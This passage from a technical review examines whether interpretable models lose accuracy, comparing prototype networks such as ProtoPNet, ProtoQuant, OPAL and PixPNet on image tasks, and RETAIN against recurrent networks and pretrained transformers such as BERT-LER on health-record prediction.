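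Better settings were not the main reason. The tuned networks also replaced squared distance with cosine similarity, the measure that Deformable ProtoPNet uses. For a latent patch $\mathbf{z}$ and a prototype $\mathbf{p}$, it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|}$$

A patch vector $\mathbf{z}$ that points in the same direction as a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ but is twice as long is a poor match by distance but a perfect match by cosine. If both vectors have length one, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{p})$, so the two measures rank matches in the same order.

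On all six backbones, networks using cosine similarity with the initial settings beat the best squared-distance networks found in the search. Deformable prototypes added little over rigid ones when both used cosine similarity. *This Looks Better than That* concludes that much of the progress credited to newer designs, such as Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, may have come from cosine similarity.

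These results are limited evidence that prototypes do not reduce accuracy. The paper describes the long search only for the prototype networks, and the baselines might also have improved with 12 days of tuning. The ResNet-50 backbone was first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, rather than on ImageNet, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the other backbones. The paper's claim of the best accuracy yet on two of the six backbones also depends on using the test photographs to choose the model. The versions chosen on validation data only matched or fell below the published results of Deformable ProtoPNet. But those results come from code without a validation set, so they are probably a little too high as well.

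Moffett and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026 and found that cosine similarity improved accuracy in five designs: ProtoPNet, TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ST-ProtoPNet (a version with extra prototypes near class boundaries). It also made ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its settings. In a user study, people perceived the cosine network's prototypes as more similar by a ratio of three to two. This is an improvement, but the network's judgments of similarity are still far from matching its users'. Elhadri and colleagues consider cosine similarity an unreliable measure of likeness and want researchers to explore alternatives.

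### Equally accurate networks with better prototypes

*This Looks Better than That* also offers some support for the Rashomon argument. In another search, the researchers looked for settings that gave both high accuracy and a high prototype score. This score averages the consistency and stability scores of Huang and colleagues with a measure of how few prototypes the network uses. These are the results for networks with rigid prototypes:

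| Backbone | Accuracy, tuned for accuracy | Accuracy, tuned for both | Prototype score, tuned for accuracy | Prototype score, tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 60.0 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 86.2% | 67.6 | 81.4 |
| VGG19 | 74.1% | 73.5% | 50.6 | 63.6 |

The prototype score rose by 13 to 14 points, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Many of the networks in the search were about equally accurate but had very different prototype scores, so a researcher who tunes only for accuracy may end up with poor prototypes even when a similarly accurate network has better ones.

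However, the search compares better and worse explanations only among prototype networks, so it cannot show that any of them is as accurate as the best opaque network. The prototype score also has the same weaknesses as the consistency score.

### From birds to ImageNet

Telling 200 bird species apart is an unusual task because the species share the same parts and differ in small details. *ComFe* (2024) observed that earlier interpretable networks scaled poorly to many classes and had no reported results on ImageNet-1K, the standard test with 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals.

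In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report such results for a method that keeps a trained classifier's backbone frozen, so its weights don't change. The method builds a codebook, a list of prototype vectors shared by all classes. Training assigns each latent patch to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity and moves that vector toward the patch. This stage uses no class labels.

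A new final layer then replaces the old one. For the patch $\mathbf{z}_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, the network computes how strongly it matches codebook vector $\mathbf{c}_m$ compared with all the others, and keeps the best match in the image:

$$p_{ij}(m) = \frac{\exp(\alpha \cos(\mathbf{z}_{ij}, \mathbf{c}_m))}{\sum_{m'} \exp(\alpha \cos(\mathbf{z}_{ij}, \mathbf{c}_{m'}))}, \qquad s_m = \max_{i,j}\, p_{ij}(m)$$

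The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply the codebook vectors compete. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the scores $s_m$, with no negative weights.

The table compares ProtoQuant on ImageNet with the original classifiers and with InfoDisent, an earlier method that also works on frozen backbones:

| Backbone | Original classifier | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 67.80% |
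| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 82.80% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 80.70% | 80.13% | 79.20% |

ProtoQuant loses 3.0 points with ResNet-50, 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with the transformer. The last figure slightly understates the loss, because Janusz and colleagues compared ProtoQuant with a transformer they had adapted to average its patch vectors before classifying. The usual version scores 81.07%, and the loss compared with that is 0.9 points.

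On birds, ProtoQuant's accuracy was 2.0 points below the original classifier's with ResNet-50 and 0.8 points below with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and it matched the original with DeiT-Small, a transformer. On cars, dogs and flowers, its accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below the original to 2.6 points above it. Prototype networks can therefore handle general image classification with a small loss of accuracy, at least when they start from a strong trained classifier.

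These figures are for the full codebook, which can produce long explanations. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy on birds was 87.8% when each species could use every prototype, compared with 88.4% for the original classifier. Keeping only the ten prototypes with the largest weights for each species reduced accuracy to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. The version with ten prototypes per species is therefore 2.3 points less accurate than the original classifier, compared with 0.6 points for the full codebook.

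The prototypes are also not very pure. On average, 47% of a prototype's best-matching patches contained the same body part, almost the same as for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's purity of 93% came from a retrained backbone and a finer grid, and it fell to 34% with the coarser grid and only the backbone's last stage retrained. Codebook training moves each vector toward the average of its assigned patches, so unlike a ProtoPNet prototype after projection, the vector may not equal any one patch. Janusz and colleagues nonetheless describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data.

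### Leaving the original predictions unchanged

Some methods lose no accuracy because they rewrite a trained classifier without changing its output. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One splits the trained final layer into part prototypes by non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables without negative entries. The other, EPIC, applies an invertible transformation to the last layer's channels, the separate numbers within each latent patch.

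The simplest case of an invertible transformation shows why the predictions can stay the same. If the final layer multiplies a list of channel values $\mathbf{f}$ by weights $\mathbf{W}$, and $\mathbf{M}$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{M}^{-1})(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f})$$

The right side gives the same logits from a new list of values, $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$. Training can adjust $\mathbf{M}$ so that each new value responds to a more recognizable part of the image. Since the equation holds for every invertible $\mathbf{M}$, unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the new values mean anything to a person.

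Carretero and colleagues object that these methods cannot change the representation they explain. If the backbone mixes a bird's throat color with the background, no later step can train it to separate them. As with PIP-Net, the prototype pictures are also examples retrieved after training.

A medical study shows how much the frozen features matter. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, grouped the patch vectors of a frozen transformer into prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue from the digestive tract. Their method describes each similarity in words such as "low" or "high" and writes short IF-THEN rules. They compared it with two opaque classifiers that received the same frozen features, which isolates the effect of the final step better than most comparisons do. The table gives AUC for separating normal from abnormal images, using features from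 the transformer's second-to-last block:

| Images and initial training | Rules | Support vector machine | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule camera, trained on endoscopy images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Capsule camera, trained on ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary endoscopy, trained on endoscopy images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary endoscopy, trained on ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

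Vasilakakis and Iakovidis count even a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum, as a black box because its inputs are unreadable features. With a backbone trained on endoscopy images, the rules lost at most 0.03. With ImageNet features, they lost 0.03 to 0.06, probably because the opaque classifiers can combine features that do not separate the tissues neatly.

The classifier adds up evidence from all the prototypes of a class. Each printed rule is short because it keeps only the strongest conditions, so a doctor who reads one sees only part of the evidence behind the score. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis nevertheless report that scoring the rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly.

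### OPAL and the strength of the baseline

Carretero and colleagues' own method, OPAL, appeared in August 2026 and trains the backbone and the explanation together. It gives each class five channels, so a network for 200 bird species has 1,000. At every grid cell, a softmax makes the channels compete, and the network then keeps each channel's highest value in the image. It scales the resulting list to length one, which gives a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and computes the logit of class $c$ as

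$$L_c = -\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{a}_c\|$$

The fixed vector $\mathbf{a}_c$ has the value $1/\sqrt{5}$ in the five channels of class $c$ and zero everywhere else. If an image of a bird activates all five channels of its species equally and no others, the distance is 0. If it activates only one of them, the distance is about 1.05. Minimizing the distance therefore requires the network to find evidence for all five. The method doesn't need ProtoPNet's cluster cost, separation cost or projection, and training takes a single stage.

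OPAL matched or beat its baseline in 39 of 45 tests on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, with an average gain of 2.9 points and a largest loss of 1.0. On ImageNet, it scored 76.1% against 76.7% for the baseline. Carretero and colleagues trained both networks in the same way, so these are properly matched baselines. They are also weak ones, as a comparison with ProtoQuant's results on birds shows:

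| Backbone | OPAL's baseline | OPAL | ProtoQuant's baseline | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |

OPAL gains 8.2 points with ResNet-50 but still scores below the opaque ResNet-50 in the ProtoQuant paper, even though Carretero and colleagues cropped the bird photographs, which usually makes the task easier. The largest ConvNeXt they tested scored 82.1% on birds, lower than the smallest one, which is another sign of weak baselines. The same training settings evidently did not suit every network. OPAL may make a network easier to train without raising the accuracy that careful training can reach.

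The choice of baseline can change whether a prototype network appears to lose accuracy. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 84.3% on birds, which is no loss against OPAL's baseline but a loss of 4.1 points against ProtoQuant's. Comparisons across backbones are even less reliable. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet as 5.0 points below their ConvNeXt baseline, but Chen and colleagues obtained ProtoPNet's 79.2% with ResNet-34, an older network.

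Most of OPAL's accuracy gain came from its fixed class vectors, which a network without localized explanations could use too. One component test kept these vectors but removed the competition between channels and averaged over the image instead of taking the maximum. This version's mean accuracy over the five datasets was 90.1%, compared with 88.8% for the baseline and 90.3% for the full method. Tying the evidence to particular places in the image did not lower accuracy on average.

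### What the explanation gives up

Accuracy and explanation can still conflict. Removing the competition between OPAL's channels raised accuracy from 92.8% to 93.2% on pets and from 86.9% to 87.2% on dogs, but the five prototypes of a class then nearly always had their best match in the same place. On a scale from 0 (five different grid cells) to 100 (a single cell), overlap rose from 1.0 to 93.2 on pets and from 4.9 to 93.6 on dogs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the version whose five prototypes per class give nearly the same explanation.

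OPAL also lacks ProtoPNet's direct link to training photographs. Its prototypes are fixed channels, and the example patches people see are places where other images activate the same channel. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that several other descendants of ProtoPNet leave out projection, usually because this improves accuracy. ViT-Net, the most accurate network in its comparison, reached 91.6% on cropped bird images. It skips projection and has more layers after the prototypes, so its prediction is not a simple sum of matches.

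Projection may not have to reduce accuracy much. *This Looks Better than That* notes that it can lower accuracy early in training but the effect settles over time. The researchers therefore kept training until three projections in a row brought no improvement, and their networks reached the accuracies above with prototypes that equal real training patches.

Guaranteeing that a match depends on only a small part of the image has a clearer price. PixPNet's accuracy on full bird photographs fell with the size of the receptive field, down to 72.9% when a patch could depend on an average of 8% of the image. The pattern was the same for cars, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*:

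| Average share of the image that can affect a patch | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|
| 15.8% | 80.1% |
| 33.5% | 81.7% |
| 52.5% | 84.9% |
| 70.4% | 86.4% |

The networks also differ in depth, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. But a developer who wants this guarantee from an existing backbone loses both its later layers and the information from distant pixels.

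## Whether RETAIN loses accuracy

RETAIN's matched baseline is an ordinary recurrent network that is trained on the same records but isn't required to compute its logit as a sum over the codes.

### The 2016 heart-failure test

Choi and colleagues compared 3,884 Sutter Health patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 patients of similar age, sex and location who did not. Each model received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the same date for the patients without one. They trained the models on 75% of the patients, chose settings on 10% and tested on the remaining 15%.

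| Model | Uses the order of visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | no | 0.7900 |
| Small neural network on code counts | no | 0.8256 |
| Two-layer recurrent network | yes | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with visit-level attention only | yes | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | yes | 0.8705 |

RETAIN was about as accurate as the opaque recurrent network of its day. The standard deviations are about 0.01, so the test could not have detected a loss of a few thousandths, but a large loss is very unlikely. The main drawback was training time. RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the data, which took roughly five minutes, while the recurrent network needed about 10, which took roughly two.

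RETAIN's lead of 0.08 over logistic regression is harder to interpret. The small neural network scored 0.036 higher than logistic regression on the same counts, so nearly half of RETAIN's lead may come from combining codes in nonlinear ways rather than from the order of visits. The counts didn't include when a code had occurred, and separate counts for recent months might have narrowed the gap further.

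In a second test, the models predicted which of 283 groups of diagnoses would appear at a patient's next visit. RETAIN did lose a little accuracy here. Its ten most probable diagnoses included 67.7% of the correct ones, compared with 69.1% for the recurrent network and 65.0% for the small network that used counts. Choi and colleagues infer that the frequency of past diagnoses matters more for this task than their order.

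Both tests used records from a single health system, and the first covered only one disease. RETAIN's designers ran both tests. They describe searching over settings for RETAIN but list only the final settings for the baselines.

### Tests by other researchers

Rongali and colleagues compared RETAIN with CLOUT, their own recurrent network, at predicting death among the 7,537 MIMIC-III patients. With diagnosis codes alone, RETAIN had an AUC of 0.82 and an ordinary LSTM 0.83. With drugs and laboratory results added, RETAIN reached 0.86, logistic regression 0.82 and the best version of CLOUT 0.89. RETAIN's gain from the extra data (0.04) was therefore larger than the gain from replacing it with CLOUT (0.03).

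RETAIN's worst result comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*. They predicted the diagnosis categories of each patient's next visit, using MIMIC-III and the insurance claims of 4,925 heart-failure patients. They trained each model twice, once with code embeddings learned from the patient records alone and once with embeddings computed from the codes' written descriptions. The descriptions gave related codes, such as "chronic diastolic heart failure" and "rheumatic heart failure", similar embeddings from the start.

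The table shows precision among the top five guesses, which is the number of correct categories divided by five or by the number of categories in the visit, whichever is smaller. Dipole is a recurrent network with attention that processes the visits in both directions.

| Model | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III, with descriptions | Claims | Claims, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current visit only | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.445 | 0.495 |
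| Recurrent network | 0.662 | 0.716 | 0.489 | 0.517 |
| Dipole | 0.660 | 0.707 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| RETAIN | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.375 | 0.514 |

On the claims, RETAIN came last of the six models tested, behind even the one that ignores all earlier visits. The poor embeddings are a more likely cause than the one Ma and colleagues suggest, which is that using visit embeddings directly in the final prediction doesn't suit these data. The version of RETAIN with descriptions also uses them directly, yet it did nearly as well as the recurrent network. That version also had embeddings of 300 numbers instead of 150, so the descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

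Ma and colleagues may also have lowered RETAIN's accuracy by using the same regularization, a penalty on large weights, for every model. The penalty was ten times as strong as the one Choi and colleagues had chosen for RETAIN.

Like PredictPTB, the version with descriptions applies a nonlinear function to the sum of each visit's code vectors, so it lacks RETAIN's exact contribution scores.

### RETAIN against pretrained transformers

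In August 2026, researchers at the drug company Sanofi compared RETAIN with much larger models. Their paper, *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026), introduced BERT-LER, a transformer that reads a patient's codes in date order. BERT-LER sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth of values to the highest.

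BERT-LER first trains on records without outcome labels, learning to predict a hidden 15% of the codes from the rest. This pretraining teaches it which codes tend to occur together before it trains on any examples of the outcome it will predict. The dataset covers 75 million patients, but Du and colleagues set aside only about half for pretraining, and the best model was pretrained on 20 million.

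They tested the models on EHRShot, a public set of 14 prediction tasks with records of 6,739 Stanford patients. CLMBR is a transformer pretrained on Stanford records. Med-BERT is a transformer that Du and colleagues pretrained on the same data as BERT-LER, but with diagnoses and demographic details only. The table gives AUC for six of the tasks and the average over all 14:

| Task | CLMBR | BERT-LER | Med-BERT | RETAIN |
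|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Anemia (lab result) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Low sodium (lab result) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Hypertension | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Celiac disease | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Lupus | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Average of 14 tasks | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

CLMBR scored higher than RETAIN on every task. RETAIN scored higher than BERT-LER only on celiac disease, where the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. RETAIN did no better than guessing on lupus, but it clearly beat Med-BERT on two of the laboratory tasks, anemia and low platelets.

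Du and colleagues also predicted how asthma would develop over one year, in three tasks. The first was to predict which patients with controlled asthma would lose control of it. The second was to predict whether these patients would stay controlled, develop symptoms or have a serious attack (an exacerbation). The third was to predict which patients who already had symptoms would have such an attack. One of the baselines was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

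| Model | Loss of control | Three outcomes | Exacerbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-LER | 0.682 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.647 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Med-BERT | 0.622 | 0.606 | 0.665 |
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.666 |
| RETAIN | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.650 |

RETAIN had the lowest AUC on all three tasks. It was clearly worse than logistic regression only on the three-outcome task, but clearly worse than XGBoost on all three tasks. In 2016, RETAIN's accuracy had been a reason to prefer it to simple models that used code counts, but it had no accuracy advantage in this comparison.

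### Top features for anemia and asthma

Du and colleagues report that none of RETAIN's top features for the anemia task were clearly linked to anemia. BERT-LER's top features included red blood cell measurements and gut disorders, which have known links to it. Yet RETAIN had an AUC of 0.80, so it must have used some useful signal. One possible source is that doctors order some tests mainly for hospital patients, so a test's code can indicate how ill someone is even if it has no direct connection with anemia.

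For asthma, RETAIN's top features largely agreed with those of BERT-LER and XGBoost. All three models ranked codes for asthma severity and asthma drugs high. But RETAIN's AUC for predicting loss of asthma control was only 0.593, so sensible top features don't guarantee accurate predictions.

Du and colleagues judged all these lists by whether they made medical sense. They acknowledge not formally testing whether BERT-LER's explanations are faithful. Those explanations come from integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, so BERT-LER is more accurate than RETAIN but lacks its exact sum of input contributions.

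### What pretraining explains

BERT-LER differs from RETAIN in both architecture and pretraining. Du and colleagues did not train a version of BERT-LER without pretraining, so it is unclear from their results how much of its lead over RETAIN comes from each difference.

Pretraining should help most with rare conditions, for which a model has few labeled examples. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect with their code descriptions. On MIMIC-III, RETAIN made no correct predictions for the rarest quarter of diagnosis categories until they added the descriptions.

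The laboratory values also contributed to BERT-LER's accuracy. When Du and colleagues removed them but kept the codes for the tests, the model's AUC for anemia fell from 0.910 to 0.787, slightly below RETAIN's 0.800. For low sodium it fell from 0.867 to 0.698.

A better test of RETAIN's architecture is a comparison with another model that has no pretraining. Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues (2026), in *ReToP*, provide one on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. Both models were baselines for a system of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favor either:

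| Task | RETAIN | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Death at the next hospital visit | 0.591 ± 0.039 | 0.633 ± 0.034 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 0.646 ± 0.012 | 0.658 ± 0.012 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.729 ± 0.007 | 0.730 ± 0.007 |

RETAIN performs slightly worse in each comparison, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. If its architecture makes it less accurate than a recurrent network, the loss is probably about a point on the two tasks with enough cases to measure it.

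Pretrained language models did better than RETAIN on some of these tasks, but not consistently. ModernBERT, which Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues trained on records written out as text, scored 0.710 for readmission and 0.804 for long stays, but only 0.580 for death, no better than RETAIN. A much larger Llama model scored 0.649 for readmission, about the same as RETAIN.

*Risk Horizons* (Qu and Färber, 2026) compared RETAIN with a version of Med-BERT, using the same training procedure and 64-dimensional embeddings for both. The paper describes no pretraining for either model. The models predicted the diagnoses, procedures and drugs at a patient's next visit in MIMIC-IV, and neither was clearly better. Med-BERT's top ten predictions contained more of the correct codes (40.2% against 36.3%), but RETAIN scored higher on a measure that rewards placing correct codes near the top of the list (0.471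 against 0.414).

### Why XGBoost did better on asthma

XGBoost had no pretraining either, and it received the same laboratory values as RETAIN. Because it was a baseline, the authors' interest in their own model can't easily explain XGBoost's lead. Three other causes are plausible.

RETAIN's architecture makes counting difficult. Suppose the same inhaler code is the only code at each of $n$ visits, with embedding $\mathbf{v}$, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the same every time. The visit weights sum to one, so the context vector is

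$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j(\boldsymbol{\beta} \odot \mathbf{v}) = \boldsymbol{\beta} \odot \mathbf{v}$$

The result is the same for 2 visits as for 12. A logistic regression on counts would add six times as much to the logit for 12 prescriptions as for 2. RETAIN's recurrent networks can change $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ as a code recurs, but they have to learn to do so from the data. In asthma, frequent use of a rescue inhaler is a known warning sign, so counts are likely to be useful.

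The number of codes may also have hurt RETAIN's accuracy. Choi and colleagues grouped their codes into 615 categories and trained on about 24,600 patients. Du and colleagues' transformer has a vocabulary of about 150,000 codes, and the first two asthma tasks had only 19,575 training patients. If RETAIN used a similar vocabulary, it had to learn vectors for many codes that hardly any patient had, and grouping the codes first might have helped.

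RETAIN's settings may have been poor as well. Du and colleagues tried 18 combinations for RETAIN and 72 for XGBoost. The best embedding size for RETAIN was always the smallest they tried, and the best learning rate on two of the three tasks was the largest, so better values may lie outside those ranges. Choi and colleagues had chosen a dropout rate of 0.6, which means that training randomly ignores 60% of certain values to prevent memorization, but Du and colleagues tried nothing above 0.4. But they also tried only 18 combinations for their own model, BERT-LER.

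### Tasks on which RETAIN still does well

In at least one comparison, RETAIN scored almost as well as a newer system. *D2MDT* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents act as doctors from different departments and discuss a patient, and their report is combined with the outputs of models trained on patient measurements. In predicting death in the hospital, this system had an AUC of 0.846 on MIMIC-III and 0.874 on MIMIC-IV. RETAIN scored 0.842 and 0.871, with an uncertainty of about 0.02.

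The gap was larger for the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die. On MIMIC-IV, the agents' system scored 0.653 and RETAIN 0.574, each with an uncertainty of about 0.05. RETAIN had a higher AUC on both datasets than the two other conventional deep networks that Liang and colleagues tested.

Qu and Färber tested RETAIN on eICU, a set of records from many American intensive-care units, and its top ten predictions included 38.1% of the correct codes. The top ten from their own method included 33.9% without a language model and 40.1% when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reordered its candidates. The 40.1% figure is within the uncertainty of RETAIN's result.

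None of these four 2026 papers reports pretraining RETAIN. Researchers could train its code embeddings on millions of unlabeled records and then use them in the same weighted sum, which would keep the contribution scores exact. Comparing this version with BERT-LER would show how much accuracy RETAIN loses by using a readable sum.
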